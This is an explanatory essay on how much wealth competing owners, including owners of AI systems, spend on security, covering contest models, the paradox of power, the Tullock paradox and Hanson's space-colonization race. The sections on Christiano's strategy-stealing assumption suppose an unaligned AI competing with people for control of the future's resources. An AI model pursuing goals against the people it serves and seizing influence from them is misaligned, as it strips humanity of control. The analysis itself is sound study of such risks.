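# Security spending in a competitive, AI-driven world: how much wealth goes to protection, deterrence and contests

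## Spending to keep resources and spending to use them

Security spending is what people, companies and states pay to keep resources or to win them from others. It includes locks, which are worth buying only because someone might break in, but not meals, which people want for their own sake. Economists have studied such spending for decades in work on conflict, crime and defense. Researchers who think about advanced AI took up the subject later, because AI systems may one day hold and multiply great wealth for owners who do not trust one another. They want to know what fraction of that wealth would go to security, and whether the fraction would grow or shrink as the wealth grew.

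### What counts

*Final ends* are things people want for their own sake, such as good lives, knowledge and beauty. *Security spending* is the resources that serve no final end and go to protection, deterrence, threats or winning contests over resources. The *security share* is security spending divided by either total wealth or total yearly income, and the choice changes the percentage. If a country's wealth equals five years' income, and it spends 3% of its yearly income on an army, it spends only 0.6% of its wealth.

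Economists call the choice between resources for conflict and resources for use *guns and butter*. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), a survey of the field, centers on the trade-off between production and appropriation, where appropriation includes both taking what others have made and defending what one has made oneself. The models it reviews treat rivalry as a *contest*, in which parties spend resources to win a prize or a larger share of it and do not get the spending back. All spending on arms counts as spending on conflict even if no fighting occurs, because arms also serve as a deterrent and a bargaining tool.

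Spending on conflict differs from spending on production in how the inputs combine. In a factory, a new machine makes the workers beside it more productive. In a conflict, the parties' inputs combine adversarially, with each side's effort working against the other's (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*). If two equal rivals both double their guns, each still has an even chance of winning, but they have less left to spend on everything else. Skaperdas and Vaidya extend the idea from armies to lawsuits and lobbying, where each side invests in its capacity to persuade.

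A *deadweight loss* is value that is lost without anyone gaining it. Stolen goods are mostly not a deadweight loss, since the thief gains what the victim loses, but theft has other social costs. *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency* (Usher, 1987) divides these into four parts: the work the thief could have done instead, the work the victim puts into defense, the goods destroyed in the theft, and deadweight loss in the narrower textbook sense, meaning the value of things people no longer make or trade because the incentive is gone. The thief's and victim's time counts as security spending, while the destroyed goods and lost production are additional costs.

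Estimates of the cost of crime depend heavily on whether they include transfers from victims to criminals. Anderson (2021), in *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States*, estimated the annual cost at $4.71–5.76 trillion with transfers and $2.86–3.92 trillion without them, a difference of about $1.85 trillion. Even the lower range covers much more than security spending, because it also includes fear, agony and the time people lose to avoiding crime and recovering from it. A Centre College press release, *Cost of Crime in U.S. is $4.89 Trillion annually* (2022), compares the total including transfers with the $2.71 trillion that Americans spend on food and shelter. Because the crime figure includes stolen goods and distress as well as security spending, this comparison does not show how much Americans spend on protection relative to food and shelter.

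Estimates of the cost of war need the same care. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that economics courses give much attention to the deadweight losses of taxation, estimated at 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP, and little to conflict. They cite Blomberg and Hess, who estimate that the welfare cost of conflict averaged 8% of consumption across a large sample of countries over thirty years. Much of that cost is destruction and lost output, and arms are a smaller part.

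Spending on protection against accidents and nature, such as levees and smoke alarms, does not belong in the count. It guards wealth, but there is no opponent to respond by spending more, so it does not drive further spending.

Goods with both military and civilian uses are harder to classify. The internet, computers and various high-tech materials have roots in military research, but Skaperdas and Vaidya don't think such spillovers justify arms spending, because a government that wants civilian technology can pay for civilian research directly, without waiting for uncertain spillovers. They use the term "pure conflict" only for contests that bring no benefit to third parties. This excludes a football match, which the crowd enjoys, and a race for promotion in which the employer gets extra work out of the candidates. Litigation is an intermediate case because it brings facts to light, but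 well-funded parties can also pay to obscure them. A workable rule is to count only the part of the spending that the buyer would drop if the rival disappeared.

A state can have good reason to spend this way, because it may lose everything it has if it disarms alone. The spending is wasteful only compared with a world in which none of the rivals needs weapons, whether or not they could reach that world.

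### Ninety-nine percent of what?

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave a reason to doubt the common fear that even a small *unaligned* AI, one that pursues goals people do not hold, would outgrow everybody else. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Suppose also that the people divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and each with AI systems that work for it. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group can do too, and keep what it gains. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves people with about 99% of the total.

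The argument depends on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of people of about the same size has a matching plan that would win them roughly as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. People need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips can start making them at once. People would not need to spy on the unaligned AI to find the matching plan, because, as Christiano explained in the comments, an aligned AI would run whatever search procedure led the unaligned AI to its plan. He considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, including threats and recklessness, and considers a failure to align AI in the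 first place the most important.

The symmetry step relies on a game theory result from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a *unit-sum* game, each player picks an action, and the players then receive nonnegative shares that add up to one. The shares may also depend on a fact that nobody knows beforehand. The game is symmetric if relabeling the players relabels their shares in the same way and changes nothing else. Taylor proved that in such a game, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For example, with *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the total on average.

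In the proof, the rival is everyone outside the coalition. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams of the rival's size, and any leftover members can act however they like. Each team independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the rival. The teams and the rival are then in identical positions in the game, so all *k* groups have the same expected share. Since the shares cannot add up to more than one, the rival's expected share is at most 1/*k*.

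The guarantee has limits, some of which Taylor pointed out. The coalition has to know what strategy it is copying, and because a good move in the real world depends on the player's position, it has to adapt that strategy to its own. A commenter on Taylor's post also observed that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the value. For small minorities, though, the theorem is strong enough for Christiano's argument.

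The shares don't show how much wealth is lost in the competition. Taylor defined the game so that they add up to one, even if the players burn most of the prize while competing for it. Suppose the world holds 100 units of wealth, 99 of them owned by people and one by an AI, and everyone spends 60% of their wealth on weapons. People still hold 99% of what remains, but that is only 39.6 units. Copying can make the loss worse, because if the AI's best strategy is to arm heavily, 99 groups that copy it will arm heavily too. Real people might avoid some of this spending. Christiano remarks that a large majority need not imitate a minority when it can stop the minority from doing harm. The loss then depends on how much it costs to stop them.

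Christiano fills this gap with a further premise. He expects groups with different preferences to approach *efficient* outcomes over time, because in an inefficient outcome some available change would be better for every party. Heavy mutual arming is plainly inefficient in this sense. Christiano adds that the premise is "not obvious, especially in light of bargaining failures". In the comments on his post, Lukas Finnveden noted that Taylor's argument needs a game in which one side's gain is always another's loss, and the real world is not such a game, since a party can threaten to destroy value. Wei Dai objected that expecting efficient outcomes amounts to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. So the 99% argument leaves open how large the security share is and, at best, shows who owns the rest.

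People who consume in the present can also lose influence to a rival that doesn't. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes this as its last failure, in which an AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future while people devote a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on living. If the AI starts with 1 unit of resources and people with 99, it puts in 1 unit against their 9.9 and ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might even reverse, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai thought this too dismissive, because a single loss on this scale could still forfeit much of the future's potential value. The advantage is also one-time only if people set their tenth aside and reinvest all of it. If they kept consuming out of it, the AI would pull further ahead each year. Rivalry with a party that never consumes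 therefore puts pressure on people's consumption as well as on their security spending. That consumption is not waste, though, and savings are not security spending, since their owner can later use them for things valued for their own sake.

### Three paths for the security share

As wealth grows, the share spent on security can stay constant, rise or fall. Suppose security spending is *S* = *cW*^*e*, where *W* is wealth and *c* and *e* are constants, so that the share is *cW*^(*e* − 1). Suppose also that a society with 100 units of wealth spends 5 of them on security, and its wealth then grows a hundredfold. If *e* = 1, the share is still 5%. If *e* = 0.5, security spending grows tenfold, to 50 units, but the share falls to 0.5%. If *e* = 1.2, the share rises to about 12.6% and would keep rising with wealth until it reached some limit, at most 100%. The share rises only if security spending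 grows faster than wealth, so a growing defense budget is not by itself evidence of a rising share.

It matters just as much whether the money comes out of consumption or out of investment. A country that loses 5% of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as before, stays 5% poorer than it would have been. If growth is proportional to investment and the country instead diverts 5% of its investment to weapons every year, growth of 3% a year falls to 2.85%. The loss is smaller at first, but it reaches 5% after about 35 years and about a quarter after 200 years.

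There is some evidence that conflict slows growth. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that diverting resources to conflict reduces capital formation and therefore future production. They cite a study by Benmelech and Monteiro of 115 conflicts over 75 years, in which war-torn economies lost on average a cumulative 13% of GDP within ten years of the outbreak, and about 20% in civil wars. These figures combine the effects of diverted investment and wartime destruction, so they don't show how much armed peace alone slows growth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach a similar view from theory. They find that losses that look modest in a one-period model grow when the model covers many periods, because insecurity shifts investment from innovation toward appropriation.

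How much a drag on growth matters depends on whether growth has a ceiling. The economy that is a quarter smaller after 200 years catches up to that year's target size around year 210. If the matter and energy within reach are limited, a slow civilization and a fast one may end up with nearly the same amount. Christiano gives delay little weight because astronomical events take millions of millennia, while human decisions shift the settlement of space by decades. Delay is more serious when it affects only one rival, because the others may claim the resources first. If security still takes a share of all resources, say a twentieth, after growth reaches its ceiling, that loss is permanent.

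There are four main views on how the share of wealth spent on security will change. One is that rivalry consumes a constant share however rich the rivals become, as the standard contest formulas tend to imply. Another is that unchecked races, such as a race to settle space, drive competitors to spend nearly everything they have on staying ahead. A third is that protection will stay cheap while wealth grows, so the security share will dwindle. The fourth is that capable rivals will foresee the waste and bargain to avoid it, dividing resources roughly as a fight would have divided them and keeping what the fight would have cost.

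## The view that rivalry consumes a constant share of wealth

Richer rivals can afford more weapons, and they also have more worth taking. In the standard models from the economics of conflict, security spending therefore stays a constant share of wealth as wealth grows. Under the usual assumptions, that share is one half for two equal rivals who can take everything from each other.

Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, wrote the first model of this kind in 1954 because he thought a theory of economic development had to allow for people taking things as well as making them. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the model had no discernible impact, unlike his work in econometrics. The formula that later became standard comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on *rent-seeking*, which is spending to win a privilege, such as a subsidy or a monopoly, rather than to produce something. Jack Hirshleifer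 and Herschel Grossman led a revival of Haavelmo's question from about 1990, joined by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, among others. Their models describe rivals under anarchy, meaning that no authority can enforce a promise to disarm.

### From guns to winnings

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. Write *G*₁ and *G*₂ for what the two sides spend on guns. In Tullock's version, known as the *ratio form*, side 1 wins with probability

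*p*₁ = *G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*).

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly a lead in spending turns into a lead in winnings. A side with twice its rival's guns wins 59% of the time if *m* = 0.5, 67% if *m* = 1 and 80% if *m* = 2. These probabilities can also be read as the share of the prize each side gets if they divide it without a fight. Players who care only about the average outcome value the two equally.

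Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two ways to justify the formula. The first derives it from axioms, chiefly that the outcome between two parties depends only on their own guns, not on those of bystanders. The second assumes that each side's strength is its guns multiplied by a random number, which represents luck, and that the stronger side wins. With a suitable distribution for the random number, this gives the ratio form, and a higher *m* means that luck matters less.

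If luck is instead added to the guns, a different formula comes out. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this *difference form*, in which

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁))).

Under the difference form, the odds depend only on the gap between the two sides' guns, and *k* measures how sensitive they are to it. With *k* = 0.1, a lead of 10 guns wins 73% of the time, whether the rival has 10 guns or 10 million. Under the ratio form, the same lead helps a lot against a rival with 10 guns but hardly at all against a rival with 10 million. Multiplying both sides' guns by a thousand leaves the odds unchanged under the ratio form but can turn a close contest into an almost certain win under the difference form. Most of the disagreement between these models about wealth and security spending comes from whether the odds depend on the ratio or the gap.

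### Fighting over a prize

Take *n* equal rivals in a contest for a prize worth *V*. Rival *i* chooses its guns *G*ᵢ to make *p*ᵢ*V* − *G*ᵢ as large as possible, so it keeps buying until one more unit of guns raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. When everybody spends the same amount *G*, one more unit raises a rival's chance of winning by *m*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*G*). Multiplying this by *V* and setting it equal to 1 gives *G* = *m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². All *n* rivals together then spend

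*m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no rival could do better by changing its own spending alone. With two rivals and *m* = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half of it. With ten rivals, the total rises to 90%. Doubling the prize doubles the spending, so the percentage stays the same. The formula holds only when the total it gives is no more than *V*. If *m* is high enough to push the total above *V*, rivals who each spent a fixed amount would lose money on average, so they have to randomize how much they spend.

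All the rivals would be better off sharing the prize equally without guns, but under the ratio form they can't reach that outcome on their own. If nobody else has guns, the smallest investment in them wins the whole prize, so somebody will make it. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw of the ratio form, because in the real world some neighbors live in peace and some countries submit without fighting.

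### When rivals can take everything

In the prize model, guns cost something but do not affect how much there is to win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also present a model in which they do, because each rival divides the same stock of resources between guns and butter. Suppose that each of *n* rivals has resources *R*, that whatever it does not spend on guns becomes butter, and that all the butter goes into a common pot for the winner. Rival *i* now maximizes

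*p*ᵢ × (total butter).

An extra unit of guns raises *p*ᵢ, as before, but it also takes a unit of butter out of the pot. The rival feels this loss only in proportion to its chance of winning, since the butter would probably have ended up with someone else. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so

[*m*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*G*)] × *n*(*R* − *G*) = 1/*n*.

Solving for *G* gives the share of resources that goes to guns:

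*G*/*R* = *m*(*n* − 1) / (1 + *m*(*n* − 1)).

The right-hand side does not contain *R*, so the gun share does not depend on how rich the rivals are. At *m* = 1, it is one half for two rivals and nine tenths for ten. The prize model gives the same shares, but only at *m* = 1. At *m* = 2, two rivals spend the equivalent of the whole prize in the prize model and two thirds of their resources in this one.

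A built-in advantage that always belongs to the same side affects who gets the butter, but it does not reduce the total spent on guns. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula that weights the two sides' guns by φ and 1 − φ, and Grossman and Kim used it to distinguish offense from defense. In a short calculation with equal resources, *m* = 1 and φ = 0.9, the favored side wins three quarters of the time and spends only a quarter of its resources on guns. The other side spends three quarters of its own to make up for its handicap, so together they still spend half. The result would be different if each side had an advantage in guarding its own holdings.

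Few owners risk losing everything they have, and the model is easy to adapt. Let *t* be the *insecure portion*, the part of each side's butter that goes into the common pot, while the rest stays with its maker. For two rivals and *m* = 1, the balance of gain and loss becomes

*t*(*R* − *G*)/(2*G*) = 1 − *t*/2,

which gives *G*/*R* = *t*/2. If rivals can contest a tenth of everything, they spend 5% on guns. The share is again the same at every level of wealth, as long as *t* is. A constant security share can therefore be small, and the one half of the textbook case is a result for *t* = 1.

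The models have a single period and a single kind of resource, so they don't distinguish wealth from income. The percentages apply to whichever one *R* represents.

High decisiveness may also mean that the rivalry does not last. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) found that anarchy, in which rivals all produce and fight, can continue indefinitely only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to remain viable. Otherwise it dissolves, for instance into a hierarchy. So a constant share of nine tenths is unlikely to last if the remaining tenth can't sustain the rivals.

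### How the formula decides the answer

The other formulas give different trends. The calculations below apply these formulas to the guns-and-butter model and are not published estimates.

Start with the difference form and two equal rivals who can take everything. When the sides are level, one more unit of guns raises a rival's chance of winning by *k*/4. The pot holds 2(*R* − *G*), and the lost butter costs the rival half a unit. Hence

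(*k*/4) × 2(*R* − *G*) = 1/2, or *R* − *G* = 1/*k*.

Each side keeps 1/*k* units of butter, no matter how rich it is, and spends everything else on guns. If *k* = 0.1, each keeps 10 units, so rivals with 1,000 units each spend 990 on guns, and rivals with 10 or less don't arm. The security share for a side with wealth *R* is 1 − 1/(*kR*), which rises toward 100% as wealth grows. The share also rises with the number of rivals, because each of *n* rivals keeps only 1/(*k*(*n* − 1)) units.

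If a fixed outlay *F* instead makes a holding safe against any attack, the share is *F*/*R*, which falls toward zero as *R* grows. The table compares the cases.

| Resources of each side | Ratio form, everything insecure | Ratio form, a tenth insecure | Difference form, *k* = 0.1 | Fixed cost of safety, *F* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 99% | 0.5% |
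| 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 99.9% | 0.05% |

The difference form has the same effect in a contest for a fixed prize. Hirshleifer showed that two equal rivals will both stay unarmed if the prize is worth no more than 4/*k*. With *k* = 0.04, they can share a prize of 100 in peace. If one values it at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66, while the second submits, spending nothing and keeping about 7% of the prize. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, completed the analysis and found four possible outcomes, which are peace, submission, insurgency and war. In an insurgency, the stronger side spends a steady amount and the weaker one alternates unpredictably between doing nothing and striking hard. In a war, both sides randomize their spending.

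After a change of units, only the product *kV* matters in the prize contest, so a bigger prize has the same effect as less luck. Results for contests with almost no luck therefore also apply to very large prizes. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) shows that when rivals in such contests value the prize equally, their expected profits approach zero, so on average they spend nearly all of its value. Some contestants stay out altogether, while others sometimes bid close to the full value of the prize and sometimes little or nothing. For two equal rivals, *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) proves that there is only one equilibrium and gives an upper limit on how much of the prize is left after their spending. If rivals grew richer while *k* stayed fixed, they would thus go from complete peace to wasting almost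 all of the prize.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes under close to ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He thought the difference form fits better when there are refuges, information is poor and victors are exhausted, because the loser then need not lose everything. He also cited Trevor Dupuy's work on battles between German and Allied forces in the Second World War. In Dupuy's curves, extra force helps most when the two sides are about equal. Of the two formulas, only the difference form reproduces this pattern.

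That evidence concerns battles at one scale, however, and the question here is what happens when both sides become a thousand times richer.

There is little data on this, but the ratio form is the better guess. A lead of ten soldiers should matter less between armies of millions than between two villages. Ewerhart mentions that several economists have proposed modified versions of the difference form because it responds badly to changes in scale. If *k* shrinks in proportion as wealth grows, *kR* stays the same, and so does the security share.

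This is also the strongest argument for the constant-share view. If both sides become a thousand times richer and buy a thousand times as many weapons, the contest changes only in scale, and neither side is any safer. The argument applies equally to farmers, states and the owners of AI systems. But it assumes that the insecure portion and the decisiveness stay the same as wealth grows, and the models give no reason why they should. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas when they wrote their survey.

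### Poor rivals against rich ones

Rivals rarely have equal wealth. Suppose one side has 60 units and the other 40, with *m* = 1 and everything insecure. Each side spends 25 on guns, because both are competing for the same pool of butter. They split the remaining 50 units of butter equally, so the richer side loses its 20-unit lead.

Hirshleifer called this tendency the *paradox of power*. The poorer side gives up little by arming, since its own butter is a small part of the pot, and it could gain a great deal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive side is also at a disadvantage in the contest. If two rivals have equal resources but one turns them into butter four times as efficiently, the more efficient rival wins only a third of the time at *m* = 1, because it gives up more butter for each gun.

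A side can't spend more than it has, which limits the paradox. At *m* = 1 the two sides arm equally only if the poorer one has more than a third of the richer one's resources. Beyond that point the poorer side spends everything on guns. Consider the division from Christiano's example, with 99 units on one side and 1 on the other. The poor side arms with its whole unit. The rich side chooses *G* to maximize

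[*G*/(*G* + 1)] × (99 − *G*),

which leads to *G*² + 2*G* − 99 = 0, and so to *G* = 9. The two sides have spent 10 units between them, and the remaining 90 are split 81 to 9. The poor side has turned 1% of the wealth into 10% of what is left. The rich side has lost 18 units, more than half of them to waste.

Inequality nevertheless lowers total spending on guns from half of all resources to 10%. The share falls further if only the rich side grows. With 9,999 units against 1, the rich side spends 99, or about 1%. If both sides grow at the same rate, the share stays at 10%.

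The result also changes greatly if the 99 units belong to 99 separate groups who do not trust one another. There are then 100 equal rivals, and the formula gives a gun share of 99%, which leaves only 1 unit of butter out of 100. People still get 99% of that butter, as follows from the symmetry argument, but this is less than 1 unit, compared with the 81 they would keep if they acted as one. Under these assumptions, people lose far more because they distrust one another than because of the AI.

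The paradox depends on the poor side being able to reach all of the rich side's wealth, put everything it has into weapons without starving, and get as much from each gun as the rich side does. It also depends on neither side minding risk. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if the parties were risk-averse, or if their inputs complemented one another in production, the richer side would tend to have the better chance of winning. A more decisive technology also weakens the paradox. With *m* = 3, the poor side in the 99-to-1 example ends up with about 1.4% of what is left, and with *m* = 5 it gets only 0.6%, less than the share it started with. The waste also shrinks, to about 5% and 4% of all resources. A more decisive technology raises spending between equals but can lower it between very unequal rivals, because moderate spending is enough to overwhelm the weaker one.

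Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power in a laboratory experiment and found support for it. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) write that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. They see the same mechanism behind political redistribution from rich to poor.

In all of these models, the rivals choose only once. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer struggle, in which two players fight a series of battles for one final prize. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of wins ahead, a player who falls behind through early bad luck spends less because its prospects are poor, and the leader can then spend less too. Total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large the required lead. The result changes if a player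 has to win many battles in a row. A single defeat then wipes out the leader's progress, so both keep fighting hard, and their total spending approaches the value of the prize as the required streak gets longer. Deng and colleagues proved that total spending can get arbitrarily close to the value of the prize exactly when leads remain easy to reverse and the leader still has reason to keep fighting.

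In AI-driven rivalry, a lasting lead would discourage the laggards and save resources, but it would also hand the prize to whoever was ahead early. Frequent technological upsets would keep everyone spending. *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (Mehlum and Moene, 2016) models a struggle over time in which incumbents defend a position against challengers. Contrary to what one-shot models imply, unequal power can intensify this struggle, and the waste can be greatest when the groups are unequal and the incumbent's position also carries an advantage.

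### Two galaxies

Wei Dai, one of the critics of the strategy-stealing assumption, applied the prize contest to space in April 2026. In his toy model, two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2 by using up some of what they own. If player A uses up *c*_A and player B uses up *c*_B, player A ends up with

(0.5 − *c*_A) + *c*_A/(*c*_A + *c*_B).

The first part is what A keeps of Galaxy 1, and the second is its share of Galaxy 2. In equilibrium, each player uses up 0.25 of a galaxy, half of its holdings, and they split Galaxy 2 evenly. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the whole galaxy it would have had under a peaceful division, so the contest uses up a quarter of the two galaxies.

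This is the earlier result for two rivals and *m* = 1, in which they use up half the prize. Here the loss is a smaller share of the total wealth because Galaxy 1 was never at risk. The loss is proportional to decisiveness, *m*, so at *m* = 0.1 the players would lose only 2.5% of the two galaxies. Other participants in the discussion in effect argued for a very low *m*. They doubted that extra resources would win much extra territory, since a small fraction of a galaxy's energy might already send probes out at close to the highest useful speed.

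When the prize is much larger than the players' initial wealth, a contest can consume a small share of the total even if they spend everything they have. Suppose the same two players compete for ten galaxies instead of one. Each would like to spend 2.5 galaxies on the contest but has only half a galaxy, so each spends all of it. Together they lose one galaxy out of eleven, or about 9%. The loss stays that small only if the contest ends there. If the winners can spend their new galaxies on another round, they face the same incentive with much larger holdings.

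### Why real contests often cost less

In 1972 Tullock noticed that politics does not seem to work as such models suggest. He asked why there was so little money in American politics, given what the government had to hand out. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while public spending and the costs of regulation ran to hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found the same puzzle three decades later. Candidates, parties and organizations raised and spent about $3 billion in the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year.

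The gap is just as wide in single industries. Defense contractors and people associated with them contributed $13.2 million in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Crop producers and processors contributed $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports. The best-known case is the sugar subsidy, which the House passed by 267 to 146 in 1985. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by Thomas Stratmann that the House would have rejected it by 210 to 203 without the industry's contributions. Contributions of $192,000 had therefore apparently secured a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

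Two rivals with *m* = 1 would have spent half of the prize. For defense contracts that would be $67 billion, about five thousand times the actual contributions. This comparison overstates the gap, because contractors have to deliver something for the money and only their extra profit is a prize. But even if that profit were just 5% of the contracts, the formula would predict more than $3 billion. Campaign contributions also exclude spending on *lobbying*, though according to Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006), that too is a small fraction of GDP.

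One explanation is that most of the budget is not open to lobbying. Marginal Revolution notes that voters have the dominant say over major programs such as Social Security, which amounts to a small insecure portion *t*. This doesn't explain why lobbyists don't spend more on the many smaller policies that voters never look at. Another explanation is that money has little effect on the outcome, which amounts to a low *m*. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) argues that a few investors earn very large returns, many get nothing, and the average return is modest. Ansolabehere and colleagues likewise report that only about one in four earlier studies supports the popular idea that contributions buy votes in Congress.

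Their own explanation is that most campaign money is not an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in 2000, at an average of roughly $115 each, and nobody gives $115 expecting a personal subsidy. People give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and they give more when they earn more. If companies saw contributions as a bargain, they would also give as much as the law allows. Yet only 60% of the 500 largest American companies had a political action committee, the legal vehicle for such donations, and only 4% of the committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit. On this account, much of the money is not security spending, so the contest costs even less than the total suggests.

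Campaign contributions are also one of the few cases with a long record. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that contributions have not risen appreciably as a percentage of GDP in more than a hundred years and have probably fallen. That fits a constant or slowly declining share, but one far below one half. However, American politics has courts, elections and limits on donations, and the rivals in the models have none of these. The low cost of American politics may mean that institutions can keep *t* and *m* small, but it is weak evidence about owners with no institutions above them.

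People regularly spend more than the theory predicts in experiments that impose the ratio form, as Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report in *Experimental Research on Contests*. In a typical experiment, subjects buy chances to win a sum of money, and each subject's probability of winning is their share of the total spending. Proposed explanations for the overspending include mistakes, impulsiveness, the joy of winning and the wish to beat others. Earlier work on pooled data from 30 contests, which Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisit in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, found that overspending increases with the number of contestants. In unequal contests, however, weaker players often get discouraged and spend less, as in the models of long struggles.

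The experiments can't show which formula holds outside the laboratory, because the experimenter chooses it. But they make it unlikely that spending on lobbying is low simply because people hold back from wasteful contests. When spending reliably improves their chance of winning a prize that is genuinely open to competition, people spend, and often spend too much. AI systems that bid on their owners' behalf might avoid the impulsive part of this overspending, but they would still spend the equilibrium amount.

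## The view that unchecked races consume almost everything

In the contest models, a fixed set of rivals each decide how much to spend. Over very long periods, competition also changes who the rivals are. Those who spend less on security lose wealth to those who spend more, until heavy spenders own nearly everything. On this view, the security share drifts toward 100% even if most people want it to be low, because those people end up with little of the wealth.

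The economist Robin Hanson gave the most detailed version of this argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to know what a wave of alien settlers would leave behind, and whether such a wave could already have passed Earth without astronomers noticing.

### A race with no referee

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered *oases*, such as stars. Colonists send out *seeds*, craft that can build a colony from whatever they find at an oasis. Each colony grows and then launches its own seeds toward oases farther out. In this model, an empty oasis belongs to whoever lands there first, because Hanson doubts that any authority could enforce a claim to it against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

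He also assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that colonies are free to act on it, and that the process goes on for a long time. Slower colonies can survive without changing their minds, but they fall behind the front. After enough generations, everyone at the front descends from colonists who did whatever moves a lineage forward fastest. Selection has then determined how the leading colonists behave, regardless of what the first colonists wanted.

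Hanson therefore thinks he can predict some things about such distant settlers by working out which strategy is fastest, without having to guess their values.

### How long to stay and how many seeds to launch

Suppose a colony grows for a time *s* and then launches seeds that fly a distance *x* at speed *v*. One generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The leading colonists make this speed as high as they can without dying out. If *R*(*s*) is what the colony can spend on seeds after time *s*, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip, then each colony founds on average

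*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies, and *G* must be at least 1.

At a stable frontier, *G*, the average number of a frontier colony's seeds that found new colonies, is exactly 1, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. If *G* were 2, some colonists could launch earlier or aim farther, accept fewer surviving offspring, and pull ahead of the rest.

The length of the stay follows from a second condition:

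*s* × (the colony's growth rate at launch) = *x* × (the seeds' death rate per unit of distance).

Colonists stay longer if colonies grow slowly, and fly farther if the trip is safe. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to make, so colonists improve speed and toughness until the resources needed for a further improvement would be worth as much as the gain. Hanson finds that if seeds die at a constant rate along the way, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as tough.

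An example with invented numbers shows how spending on anything besides the race slows a lineage down. Suppose a colony can launch (*s*/1,000)^7 seeds after *s* years, and the seeds fly at half the speed of light and die at a rate of 1% per light-year. The fastest lineage then stays about 2,700 years at each oasis, launches about 1,100 seeds to a distance of 700 light-years, and advances at 17% of the speed of light. A second lineage spends half of each colony's resources on things it values for their own sake. It needs about 3,000 years to launch the same number of seeds, so it advances at 15.9% of the speed of light.

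The second lineage spends half of its wealth on luxury, which slows it by only 6%. Yet after a million years it is almost 11,000 light-years behind, and others have taken the oases it was heading for. If colonies grew a hundred times faster, the same luxury would slow the lineage by just 0.2%, and selection would take far longer to separate the two lineages.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that are slow to exploit, so they may leave most starlight and the mass of the stars untouched. "Almost everything" therefore means almost everything a frontier colony can use quickly. A slower wave of settlers with other values might later use the rest. Hanson calculates that this second wave would reach less than half the volume if it started from the same place and moved at less than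 79% of the first wave's speed. He does not estimate what fraction of all resources the first wave would consume.

Not all of this spending is wasteful, either. A civilization without rivals would also send seeds, but it could wait until it had built good ones and could keep most of each oasis for other purposes. The security share should therefore include only the extra spending caused by hurrying.

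### Those who stay behind

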